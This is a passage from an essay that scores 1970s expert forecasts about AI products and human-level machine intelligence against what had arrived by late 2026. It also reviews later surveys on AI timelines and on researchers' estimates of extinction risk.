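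By the mid-1980s, when the panel expected the finished prototype, IBM had an experimental dictation machine called Tangora. Its vocabulary was 5,000 words and later 20,000, far more than the 50 to 100 words of 1974. But each user had to train it on their voice and pause after every word. The panel's description required the machine to keep up with normal speech, so Tangora only partly met it.

In Computers and People (1986), Russell Paul asked whether speech recognition would stall in the marketplace because people had neglected the dictation skills they had learned over sixty years of using equipment to dictate to human transcribers. Paul worked for Lanier, an office products company, and may have had a commercial interest in the answer. Still, his question is a useful reminder of how much a typist does. If somebody dictates "see you on Tuesday, no, make that Thursday", a good typist types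 "see you on Thursday".

In 1997, Dragon Systems began selling NaturallySpeaking, a program for ordinary computers that transcribed continuous speech on general subjects after the user had trained it by reading aloud. It met the speed requirement, but users still had to correct many more errors than a competent typist would make, so it isn't a full match either.

The first good evidence of human-level accuracy came from Microsoft. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong and colleagues (2016) tested their system and professional transcribers on the same recorded telephone calls. They measured the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. On calls between strangers, the rate was 5.9 percent for the transcribers and 5.8 percent for the system. On calls between friends and relatives, the rates were 11.3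 and 11.0 percent.

IBM researchers then found that more careful transcribers could do better. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon and colleagues (2017) measured human error rates of 5.1 percent on calls between strangers and 6.8 percent on calls between family members. Microsoft's 2016 system had a slightly higher error rate than that on the first set and a much higher one on the second. The Delphi description requires an error rate as good as "a human typist", not the best typist available, so 2016 is a defensible date, but no earlier date is. A later date could also be defended, because Microsoft combined several neural networks to get the lowest error rate on recordings, which is not quite the same as building a machine to type while somebody talks.

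A stricter reading would require the typewriter to cope with different speakers and rooms, since the team imagined it in courtrooms and meetings. In *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (2020), Koenecke and colleagues tested five companies' systems and found average error rates of 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), Radford and colleagues compared it with professional transcription services on 25 varied recordings and found the human transcribers better by only a fraction of a percentage point. On this reading, the machine arrived in about 2022, 37 years later than forecast.

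Whisper also sometimes inserts whole phrases that nobody said, often during silences. Typists rarely make this kind of mistake, and it would be a serious problem in a court transcript.

Firschein and colleagues argued that a computer can't even divide speech into words without knowing the language. Recent systems support this claim. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav and colleagues, 2025) compared more than sixty speech recognisers, and the most accurate ones for English combined a network that processes sound with a large language model.

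### The universal game player

Programs mastered most of the games in the team's description one at a time. A paper at the 1973 conference discussed the "necessary conditions" for a master chess program, which nobody had yet built. Belle, a chess machine from Bell Labs, earned an American master's rating in 1983, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. By then the Canadian program Chinook had become the man-machine world champion at checkers. Quackle beat a former world champion at Scrabble in 2006, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, in 2016. In bridge, the French program NooK outscored eight world champions in 2022, though only at playing the cards, not at bidding.

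None of these programs counts as even a partial universal player, however well it played, because people built or trained each one for a single game.

Programs that accept the rules of a new game are much closer to the description. Jacques Pitrat had written one for a range of board games in France by 1968, before the Delphi study began. In 2005, Stanford researchers organised the first of a series of competitions in general game playing. Each program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game and has to play without help from its author. But the organisers write the rules in a formal logical language instead of explaining them as they would to a human opponent, and the programs generally played much worse than specialised ones.

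AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, was strong enough to beat the best existing programs at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. It used the same method for all three, starting with only the rules and learning by playing against itself. However, it needed 44 million practice games to learn chess, and DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. A person, by contrast, can learn the rules of Kalah in ten minutes and then play a reasonable game.

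The panel's definition requires that kind of teaching, in which someone explains the rules in ordinary words and perhaps plays a game or two as an example. Researchers were already making small attempts to teach machines in words in 1973. SIGART Newsletter (1973) carried a report by Teiji Furugori, at the State University of New York at Buffalo, on a simulated robot that learned to drive from English sentences. The instructor might explain that increasing speed means speeding up, and that speeding up means pushing the accelerator. The robot could already push the accelerator, so it could then obey a command to increase speed. This worked because Furugori had reduced driving to a few basic actions and objects, such as turning, pushing, lanes and brakes.

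The closest match so far is a DeepMind system that Lehrach and colleagues (2025) describe in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*. A language model reads the rules in plain English, along with records of a few games, and writes a program that simulates the game. A standard search method then uses that program to look ahead at possible moves. The researchers tested the system on ten games, including four they had invented so that the model could not have seen them before. In nine of the ten, it did at least as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong language model of the time, which chose its moves directly.

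This system learned somewhat as a person does, but the team's description also required skill "from novice to master", and the researchers did not show master-level play in the seven games on the list. An AI agent of late 2026, which can program by itself for hours, could quite possibly write a strong player for each game after hearing the rules. The agent would have to do the work itself, because downloading a chess engine is not learning. Nobody seems to have published such a test, so the table has no date. Dropping the mastery requirement could put the full match in 2025, 45 years late. Also accepting rules written in logic could put it in 2005.

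### The automatic diagnostician

The automatic diagnostician already existed, but only on a very loose reading of the team's description. *Computer-aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain* (de Dombal et al., 1972) reported a trial in Leeds with 304 patients, in which a program gave the right diagnosis in 91.8 percent of cases, compared with 79.6 percent for the most senior doctor involved. The program chose from a short list of causes of abdominal pain, using information collected by doctors, whereas the panel was thinking of something more general that took data directly from patients.

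Through the 1970s, researchers built more programs for particular areas of medicine. A session of the 1973 conference included work on the diagnosis and treatment of glaucoma, and a group at Stanford developed MYCIN, which identified likely bacterial infections and recommended antibiotics. In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, Yu and colleagues (1979) asked eight specialists to judge recommendations for ten patients with meningitis without knowing where they came from. The specialists found 65 percent of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 percent for five members of the Stanford faculty. Doctors never used MYCIN routinely, partly because they had to type in the answers to a long series of questions.

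In 1980, when the panel expected its prototype, computers could beat specialists at narrow tasks but could do nothing outside them. *Seeds of AI* (1980), a booklet connected with SUMEX-AIM, a shared computer for medical AI research, called most systems of this type "still immature" but predicted that more of them would come into practical use within a few years. INTERNIST-I, a broader program that covered most of internal medicine, did less well against experts. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) tested it on 19 difficult published cases with 43 diagnoses in total. The program got 25 right, doctors at the hospital that treated the patients got 28, and the experts who had discussed the cases in print got 35.

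Later programs took their information from patients but were not very accurate. *Evaluation of Symptom Checkers for Self Diagnosis and Triage* (Semigran et al., 2015) tested 23 websites and apps on standard cases and found that they listed the correct diagnosis first only 34 percent of the time.

The first official approval was for a narrow task. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes, without a doctor interpreting them. In a trial with about 900 patients, it detected 87 percent of those who had the condition and correctly cleared 91 percent of those who didn't. It diagnoses automatically, but only for one disease and without questioning the patient. Counting it as the product the panel forecast would cut the lag to 38 years.

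A full match needs a system that can question a patient about almost anything and interpret test results. Google's research system AMIE did both in *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (Saab et al., 2025). Actors playing patients typed their answers and sent in skin photographs, heart tracings and medical documents. Over 105 scenarios, specialists judged AMIE's diagnoses more accurate than those of primary care doctors using the same chat system. The doctors were at a disadvantage because they normally see and examine their patients. The illnesses were also scripted rather than real. As a prototype, though, AMIE does what the team described.

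Microsoft reported an even larger gap that year. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori and colleagues turned 304 difficult published cases into exercises in which the doctor or machine had to ask questions and order tests one at a time. Their system diagnosed 80 percent of the cases correctly, and the doctors 20 percent. The doctors could not look anything up or consult colleagues, as they would have done with patients like these.

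By October 2026, Utah had allowed one company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications, which doesn't require a new diagnosis. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reported that an AI from Nolla Health could now start patients on acne treatment without a visit to a doctor. The AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. A doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions afterwards for patients up to the 500th, and then check a weekly sample. So the systems with permission to act alone are still narrow, like the successful programs of the 1970s, while general diagnostic systems are used mostly in studies or as advisers.

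### The other six products

SCHOLAR was an early, partial version of the robot tutor. It could answer and ask typed questions about the geography of South America, and visitors to the 1973 conference could try it over the ARPA network. By the mid-1980s, a tutor at Carnegie Mellon University was teaching the programming language LISP. Anderson, Boyle and Reiser (1985), in *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, reported that students needed about 15 hours to cover the material with it, 11 with a human tutor and 26 on their own. The panel was therefore nearly right about teaching results in one subject.

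But the description also required the tutor to accept "verbal and bio-sensed responses". In May 2024 OpenAI showed its GPT-4o model talking a student through a geometry problem while viewing the student's screen. The date in the table is based on this demonstration and is generous, since a demonstration doesn't measure learning and a camera is at best a crude sensor of the student's body. There is better evidence for typed tutoring. *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-class Active Learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) found that Harvard physics students learned more than twice as much from an AI tutor as in a well-taught class, and in less time. The instructors had given the tutor worked solutions in advance, so it did not have to solve the problems itself.

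The forecast for seeing robots held up much better. At the 1973 debate with Lighthill, Michie showed a film of the Edinburgh robot building a toy car, and by 1974 Hitachi had a robot that used a television camera to pick objects off a moving conveyor. By about 1983 Automatix was selling vision systems for inspection and robot assembly. Engineers made the vision task easier by controlling the lighting and limiting which parts could appear in front of the camera.

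If "a wide variety" of factory environments means that this type of robot would work in many factories, the forecast was off by about three years. If it means that one robot can move from job to job as a worker does, the product still does not exist. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 industrial robots installed in 2024, and the great majority do a set task (*World Robotics 2025*). The company Figure reported in November 2025 that its human-shaped robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina, which is useful work but a single task.

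The score for automatic identification depends on what "identification" means. It can mean checking that someone is who they claim to be, which requires one comparison, or picking a stranger out of a large file. The team seems to have accepted the easier meaning, because the article says that the Identimat 2000, which measured people's hands, provided "unique personal identification". By the mid-1970s Texas Instruments was using a voice check to control entry to its computer centre, so on this reading the experts were slightly too cautious.

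Identifying a stranger took much longer. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested face recognition programs on a file of 26.6 million photographs, and the best program missed the right person in about 0.2 percent of searches. That result would put the lag at up to 40 years, though fingerprint systems could do much of this earlier. In October 2025 the European Union began recording the faces and fingerprints of foreign visitors at its borders.

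The voice-response order taker had to recognise speech as well as produce it, and producing it was far easier. One system on sale in 1974 could answer in complex sentences from a vocabulary of 16,000 words, but machines at the time could recognise only about a hundred. Companies also automated order paperwork long before they automated conversations with customers. Muehlhauser cites R1, a program that configured customers' orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986, but R1 did not take spoken questions from customers. In 2016 Amazon let people order tens of millions of products by talking to its Alexa assistant. Taking spoken orders is still not easy in restaurants. In 2025 the fast-food chain Taco Bell, which had voice AI at more than 500 drive-throughs, began to reconsider where to use it after customers complained of errors and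 one tried to order 18,000 cups of water.

The automated intelligence system was supposed to watch incoming data, connect facts and draw conclusions. From 1993, a system at the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network did this, but only with reports of large cash transactions. It linked people, accounts and businesses to find possible money laundering. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, could search the web, analyse files on almost any subject and repeat the work on a schedule, which fits the description fairly well. Its conclusions were not always right. Kosmos, a similar system for scientists, produced reports in which experts judged 79 percent of the statements accurate, according to Mitchener and colleagues (2025).

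Artificial organs had a promising start. In 1982, three years before the panel expected a prototype, surgeons in Utah gave Barney Clark a Jarvik-7 artificial heart. He lived for 112 days attached to a large machine that supplied compressed air. In 2025 an Australian man became the first person to leave hospital with a newer titanium heart made by BiVACOR, and lived with it for more than 100 days until he received a donor heart. But the description also covers livers, lungs and other organs, and no implanted machine can replace a liver.

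### What the panel could have meant

If partial systems counted as matches, eight of the nine products would have arrived by the date the experts forecast, and the automated intelligence system would have arrived 11 years late. Under the stricter rule, which excludes partial systems, the median lag is 41 or 42 years, depending on when artificial organs arrive.

The generous score is hard to believe, because six of the partial systems existed before the article came out. The team listed several of them, or others like them, as the state of the art and then gave a later date for the prototype. An expert who forecast a product for about 1980 presumably didn't mean a program that was already running, such as the one in Leeds. The experts must have expected something substantially better, which for most of the products did not come for decades.

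The experts may not have expected everything in the description. An expert with little time might have read "industrial robot" and pictured a machine that could see one kind of part, or read "robot tutor" and pictured a good typed course in algebra. Both would have been sensible forecasts for the early 1980s. The medical forecast is harder to defend this way, because narrow diagnostic programs already existed and the article described their narrowness as a limitation.

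### Why some products came so much later

Firschein and colleagues named four main obstacles in 1974: representing a problem well, perceiving the world, understanding language and reasoning with many facts. These obstacles suggest that products that depend on language or vision would come last, and for language that is roughly true. People have to be able to speak or write freely to the typewriter, the order taker, the tutor, the diagnostician and the universal game player, and all of these were at least 31 years late. The automated intelligence system also depends on language, because it has to read what people write.

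Vision fits this pattern less well. The seeing robot came almost on time because a factory can choose its lights, camera angles and parts, so factory owners could buy a useful robot without anyone having solved the general problem of perception. Robots that would need a general solution still don't exist. An office has less control over what people will say, and a talking typewriter has to accept more than a few approved sentences.

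A list of questions from the 1973 conference predicts the results better than the four obstacles do. Edward Feigenbaum, one of DENDRAL's developers, suggested what researchers should ask before choosing an application, and the SIGART Newsletter printed a partial list. The questions included whether there is an agreed way to represent the problem, whether an expert can supply the knowledge, and whether the universe of facts is small and "almost uncoupled from other possible universes". The Leeds program, MYCIN and R1 meet these conditions quite well. The full products mostly don't, because a patient may have any disease, a letter may be about any subject, and nobody knows in advance what the next game will be. Someone applying Feigenbaum's questions to the Delphi list could have guessed which products would take a long time, but not how long.

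The exact lags can easily be overinterpreted, because the five late products with full matches are closer to one late arrival than to five independent ones. All five arrived between 2016 and 2025, mainly because researchers began training large neural networks on huge amounts of sound, text and images. The diagnostician has a longer lag than the tutor largely because the panel expected it two years sooner.

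The same change affected all four obstacles. Neural networks develop their own representations during training, so programmers no longer have to choose them as they did in 1974. The team was right that a machine needs a great deal of everyday knowledge to understand language, but the successful systems learned it from text and don't store it as a list of facts for a theorem-proving program to search. Cyc, an American project begun in 1984, tried to write down common sense by hand, but after decades of work it had not produced any of the nine products.

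None of this explains the artificial organs. A computer can regulate a mechanical heart fairly easily. The harder problems were blood clots, infection, power supply and the chemistry of the liver. These are not on the team's list of obstacles because they have little to do with intelligence.

The experts also got the order wrong. They expected the talking typewriter to arrive five years after a universal game player and about three years after a robot tutor. Dictation actually came first, eight years before the spoken tutor. A typewriter can often get the words right without following the argument, but a tutor has to recognize what the student says and work out what the student has misunderstood.

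## How the human-level forecasts fared

Michie's respondents could choose 5, 10, 20 or 50 years, periods that ended in 1977, 1982, 1992 and 2022. Whether some of their answers were right depends on what a machine has to do to count as having adult human intelligence, which Michie never defined.

### Three meanings of "adult human level"

The least demanding definition of human-level intelligence is that a machine can pass as a person in conversation, a test Turing proposed in 1950. A stricter definition requires it to match ordinary adults on most intellectual tasks, and the strictest requires it to do all the work adults can do, including physical work.

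| Meaning | 1992 | 2022 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes as a person in conversation | No | Borderline | Yes, in short conversations |
| Matches adults on most intellectual tasks | No | No | Probably, for tasks of up to about a day |
| Does all the work adults can do | No | No | No |

A program did fool some people before 1992. At the first Loebner Prize contest, in November 1991, PC Therapist convinced five of the ten judges that it was human. But the organisers let each program stick to one subject, and PC Therapist's was whimsical conversation, in which a reply doesn't have to make much sense, so the program didn't have to show an adult's range of conversation.

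The answer for 2022 is less clear. In Jones and Bergen's *People Cannot Distinguish GPT-4 from a Human in a Turing Test* (2024), participants chatted for five minutes with either a person or a program. They judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human 54 percent of the time, and real humans 67 percent of the time. The test isn't very demanding, since they also judged ELIZA, which Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, to be human 22 percent of the time. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 but had finished training it in August 2022, almost exactly fifty years after the poll. In 2025 Jones and Bergen found that judges who compared a newer model with a real person usually picked the model as the human. A judge with two hours and some experience of chatbots would probably be better at telling them apart.

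Intellectual tasks took longer. In 1992 no program could read an ordinary newspaper article and discuss it sensibly. By the end of 2022 language models could do that, but they could not do much sustained work. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the best systems of 2023 could complete only AI research tasks that take a human expert seconds. By September 2026 the best systems could complete tasks that take experts hours or days.

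AI can now also do some things that almost no adult can. Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026) that OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar Millennium Prize.

Michie asked about an ordinary adult, though, and most adults' jobs have little to do with solving famous problems. AI is weaker at the things they do at work, such as learning a job over several months, remembering what a colleague wanted last week, and noticing when an instruction must be a mistake. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* describes AI as already smart enough, in a sense, for most knowledge work, but confused, prone to making things up, and bad at acting on its own initiative. At Anthropic, AI systems completed 26 percent of research and development work with only high-level human supervision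 in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. People still had to be more closely involved in the rest.

Researchers disagree about whether this is enough. In October 2026 Cybernews polled 103 of them about a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it wasn't trained for, at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3 percent thought such a system already existed. An ordinary adult is an easier standard than a well-trained person, so "probably" seems fair for tasks that someone could finish in a day from written instructions, though it would be too generous for whole jobs.

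No machine is close to doing all the work adults do. Michie's trip to the tobacconist is still a good test for a robot, especially in a building it has never seen. Robots do useful work in factories, but they can't switch occupations the way a person who loses a job loading metal parts can retrain as a roofer or a nurse.

### Which answers were right

The seventeen people who chose 10 or 20 years were wrong under all three meanings. Even if some of them rounded waits of up to 35 years to "20", that period ended in 2007, when no program could hold an ordinary conversation for long.

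The twenty people who chose 50 years could be right only about conversation, and only if GPT-4 is dated from the end of its training. On intellectual tasks, they were all too early. Someone who meant 50 years was off by about four years, which is an excellent forecast over half a century, but someone who was thinking of 25 years and rounded up was off by almost thirty.

The twenty-six people who chose more than 50 years were right if human-level intelligence is judged by intellectual tasks or by all work. They were also right if it is judged by conversation, unless GPT-4 counts as conversing at a human level.

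In 2015, Grace wrote that almost three quarters of the answers had not yet been shown wrong. On the two stricter meanings of human-level intelligence, that share is now 41 percent. The group's median answer, which was 2022 at the latest, was also too early on both. The respondents as a group were therefore somewhat too optimistic, though by only a few years for intellectual tasks.

### Famous predictions from the same period

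The field's reputation for rash forecasts rests mostly on predictions by a few individuals. Muehlhauser traced most of the predictions below to their original sources. The last, which Good made in the summer of the poll, comes from the SIGART newsletter.

| Year | Forecaster | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Herbert Simon | A computer will be world chess champion within 10 years | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, 30 years late |
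| 1960 | Herbert Simon | Machines will be capable of any work a man can do within 20 years | Still not true in 2026 |
| 1962 | I. J. Good | Machines at the level of Newton, and an explosion in science, in about 1978 | Did not happen |
| 1967 | Marvin Minsky | Researchers will have "substantially solved" artificial intelligence within a generation | Not by the late 1990s |
| 1970 | I. J. Good | An ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take 10 years | Not by 2004 |
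| 1972 | I. J. Good | An ultraintelligent machine within 5 years of a program beating the chess champion | Not by 2002 |

Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate some of these forecasts, and gives Simon's 1960 prediction as an example. Simon went on to say that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with others face to face, which makes it less clear that he had human-level machines in mind. But this doesn't make the forecast right, because Simon also said that machines would be capable of all jobs, and people could keep some jobs even then. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still hires a secretary, since her time is worth more in court.

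Other researchers of the time were much more careful. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider expected a period in which people and computers would think in partnership before machines could do much on their own. He guessed that this period would last 15 years, but said it might be 10 or 500. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, suggested in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a new type of computer, in which no single component had a function that anyone could easily describe. The neural networks that eventually did both roughly fit this description, but Shannon does not appear in lists of predictions because he gave no date.

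### Why public statements and polls differ

Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early publications in the field do not mention how soon human-level machines might arrive. Researchers who expected them soon had more reason to write about timing than those who expected a long wait. After about 1973, even the optimists largely stopped publishing predictions. The collection Muehlhauser examined has only three predictions by individuals between 1971 and 1992, two of them by the roboticist Hans Moravec.

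Readers and journalists then choose which forecasts to repeat. A commenter on *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* observed that if a group of experts had made very cautious claims in the 1960s, hardly anyone would know about them today. McCarthy, however, was both cautious and quotable. In 1977 he told a reporter that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and repeated his estimate of five to 500 years.

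Public statements from before 1980 tended to predict a shorter wait for human-level machine intelligence than later ones did. After AI Impacts cleaned up the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's collection of predictions, six from that period remained, and all six gave a wait shorter than the collection's median of 30 years. If early predictions had tended to give the same wait as later ones, each would have had an even chance of falling below the median, and the chance of all six doing so would have been one in 64.

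The six public forecasters were also bolder than the poll's respondents. Even if everyone who chose 50 years had a much shorter time in mind, at most 37 of the 63 respondents expected a wait of less than 30 years. In that case, six respondents chosen at random would all have expected less than 30 years only about 3 percent of the time. If only the seventeen who chose 10 or 20 years expected a wait that short, the chance falls to about one in 5,500. These figures treat the six forecasters as independent, which they weren't. Minsky wrote in 1961 that he believed Simon and his colleagues shared his view.

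Selection may not be the whole explanation, because most of the bold statements came years before the poll. *AI prediction case study 1* looks at the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, whose organisers thought ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. This was not absurd at the time. Computers were already doing mathematics that had required skilled people, and nobody yet had strong reason to suspect, as researchers did by 1972, that understanding English would be harder.

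In 1959 Good published a guess of 20 years, or about 1979, and by 1970 he had moved his published estimate to about 1994. So some people became more cautious, but cautious people were also less likely to publish, and the surviving evidence doesn't show which effect mattered more.

### How a dataset shrank the poll

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala used an earlier version of this collection. It contained 95 dated forecasts and listed the whole poll as one prediction of 50 years.

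How the poll is counted matters most for the period before 1980, for which Grace found only eleven other predictions. The poll is about 8 percent of the evidence from that period if it counts as one entry, and 85 percent if each respondent counts separately. Neither weight is quite right, because sixty-three people answering the same ambiguous question, many of whom probably knew each other, are less informative than sixty-three separate studies, but a single entry can't show that they disagreed.

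The paper's best-known finding, Armstrong and Sotala's report that people most often predict human-level AI in 15 to 25 years, depends less on how the poll is counted. Of their 95 forecasts, 34 (36 percent) fell 16 to 25 years ahead. Replacing the poll's entry with its 63 individual answers still gives about 32 percent, because 16 respondents chose 20 years.

The paper also concluded, mistakenly, that experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for who was an expert. The column Armstrong and Sotala used apparently recorded how people arrived at their forecasts, and several people, including Good, appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post of the same title, confirmed the error and blamed a misunderstanding between him and Armstrong.

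Armstrong also found that 54 percent of forecasters trying to build artificial general intelligence predicted it would arrive in 10 to 25 years, compared with 27 percent of other AI researchers. Those trying to build it may have known more or been more enthusiastic, so it would help to know how many of Michie's respondents were building intelligent machines themselves.

Armstrong and Sotala also argued that current forecasts probably had the same faults as failed ones because they resembled them, but AI Impacts explained why this doesn't follow. If equal numbers of people in 1980, 1990 and 2000 predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years, then by 2010 all the 10-year forecasts would have failed, but only a third of the 30-year ones. The failures would be mostly short forecasts, even though people made the same mix of forecasts each time. Similarly, someone in 1995 who looked only at the failed answers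 to the 1972 poll would have found seventeen people who all said 20 years or less, and might have concluded that the whole group was reckless.

### Two objections to giving the respondents credit

Respondents who don't know can give a late date instead of saying so. On Michie's form, "more than 50 years" was the only answer that didn't commit anyone to a number, so someone as unsure as McCarthy might well have chosen it.

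Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, suspects that people who have no idea when human-level AI will arrive usually say 10 to 50 years. Ten years seems the soonest they can defend, and more than fifty seems overconfident unless they can name a specific obstacle. If he is right, the respondents who chose 50 years are more likely to have been guessing than those who chose more than 50. Michie's respondents could name an obstacle, since every account of the field mentioned the combinatorial explosion. But nobody recorded their reasons, so we can't tell who was guessing.

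The other objection is that being right about "more than 50 years" doesn't show that the respondents knew how long human-level machine intelligence would take. On the two stricter meanings, nothing that happens from now on can prove that answer wrong, and a respondent who expected human-level machines in 2026 gets the same credit as one who expected them in 2500 or thought them impossible. The twenty-six still deserve some credit for being right that it would take longer than fifty years, since more than half of their colleagues disagreed.

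These objections weaken the claim that the respondents were good forecasters, but they weaken Grace's point about optimism much less. A respondent who was unsure and answered "more than 50 years" still wasn't predicting a thinking machine by 1992.

### What later researchers expected

AI Impacts has run the largest series of surveys since then. It asks when high-level machine intelligence will arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The organisers carried out the newest round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reported them in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

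| Asked in | Who answered | Even chance of human-level AI by | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Michie's respondents | 2022 at the latest (median answer) | Up to 50 |
| 2009 | Artificial general intelligence conference | 2040 | 31 |
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom's respondents | 2040–2050 | 27–38 |
| 2016 | AI Impacts survey | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | AI Impacts survey | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | AI Impacts survey | 2047 | 24 |
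| 2024 | AI Impacts survey | 2042 | 18 |
| 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute panel | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | 24 |

The polls in the table did not all use the same definition of human-level intelligence. In 2009 the organisers asked about passing the Turing test, and GPT-4 or its successors passed it in five-minute chats at least fifteen years before the median date. Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person, which is much easier than doing every task better and more cheaply than people.

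Even specialists mix up these definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, attaches Müller and Bostrom's definition to AI Impacts' 2023 result. A reader would conclude that researchers expected machines to meet the easier definition by 2047, but the organisers had asked about the harder one.

In 2016, AI Impacts found a gap between answers to questions about tasks and answers to questions about occupations. The gap was still there in 2024, when the forecast date was 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that does every task should be able to do every occupation. The organisers don't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps people think of things they have seen computers do when asked about "every task", but think of a nurse or a builder when asked about "every occupation".

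The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a definition that leaves out physical work, which should make the forecast date earlier. But the definition requires a commercial system to beat the top tenth of professionals in every non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel members, who include economists and policy researchers, forecast when most of them would agree that this had happened, which may be well after it happens.

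The panel's median of 2050 assumes that human-level machine intelligence arrives before 2100, which the panel gave an 80 percent chance. Without that assumption, the median is roughly 2057. An even chance overall corresponds to a 62.5 percent chance if it arrives before 2100, which is halfway between the 50 percent the panel gave for 2050 and the 75 percent it gave for 2065.

Five months later, almost half of the researchers in the Cybernews poll said artificial general intelligence already existed or would arrive within two years. Expert opinion is very unlikely to have moved by more than twenty years between May and October. Cybernews used a looser definition and a small sample.

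AI Impacts' samples are larger, but they aren't representative either. For the 2024 round, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues, and about 10 percent replied. After removing people invited by mistake, they had 1,580 respondents. They think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. Michie's sample may have overrepresented insiders, if he mostly asked people he knew in the field.

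### What later researchers said about extreme risk

AI Impacts asks people how likely they think it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. In 2023 the median answer was 5 percent and the average 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). By December 2024 the median had risen to 10 percent and the average to 18.3 percent. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance.

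In 1972 about half of those who answered the takeover question called the risk more than negligible. The similarity to the AI Impacts result may be a coincidence, because nobody knows whether Michie's respondents would have called a 5 percent risk negligible. If they wouldn't have, today's researchers are considerably more worried. A takeover is close to what AI Impacts means by disempowerment, but Michie did not mention extinction.

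Small changes in a question can greatly change people's estimates of unlikely disasters. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes a 2023 survey in which people who answered in percentages gave a median estimate of 5 percent for the chance of human extinction by 2100. When people answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was about one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

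The results also depend on who is asked. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience answered a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' question and gave an average of 50.5 percent, about three times the researchers' figure. Most of them presumably came because the subject already worried them. By contrast, Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern in an open question, though a researcher could believe in a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and still worry more about something else.

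Researchers have also returned to the Delphi method. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk over three rounds in late 2025. The experts judged 18 of them more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, as IDM reported in *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). But "catastrophe" included financial losses of more than $100 billion, which a single severe hurricane can cause, so these figures can't be compared with the answers to Michie's question about takeover or AI Impacts' question about extinction.

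### Is human-level AI always the same distance away?

A common joke is that human-level AI is always twenty years away. If experts always put it the same number of years away, their predicted date should move one year later each year, and their forecasts would contain little information about progress. In 2015 Muehlhauser looked at a chart of surveys and individual predictions and judged by eye that the median date had moved later at about that rate.

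The surveys up to 2013 fit this idea fairly well. In the roughly forty years between Michie's poll and Müller and Bostrom's surveys, the expected date moved later by about twenty to thirty-five years, depending on how Michie's bracket is read. The expected wait therefore shrank a little but stayed in the same general range.

The forecasts in AI Impacts' surveys did not stay a constant number of years away. In 2016 researchers gave a date 45 years off. The same interval would have put the date at about 2069 in December 2024, but they answered 2042. The date hardly moved from 2016 to 2022, as would be expected if people had a year in mind and saw no reason to change it. It then moved twelve years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. AI Impacts drew its participants from two conferences in 2016 and from six venues in the latest round, so the groups weren't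 identical, but a change of that size in a single year is hard to explain by sampling alone.

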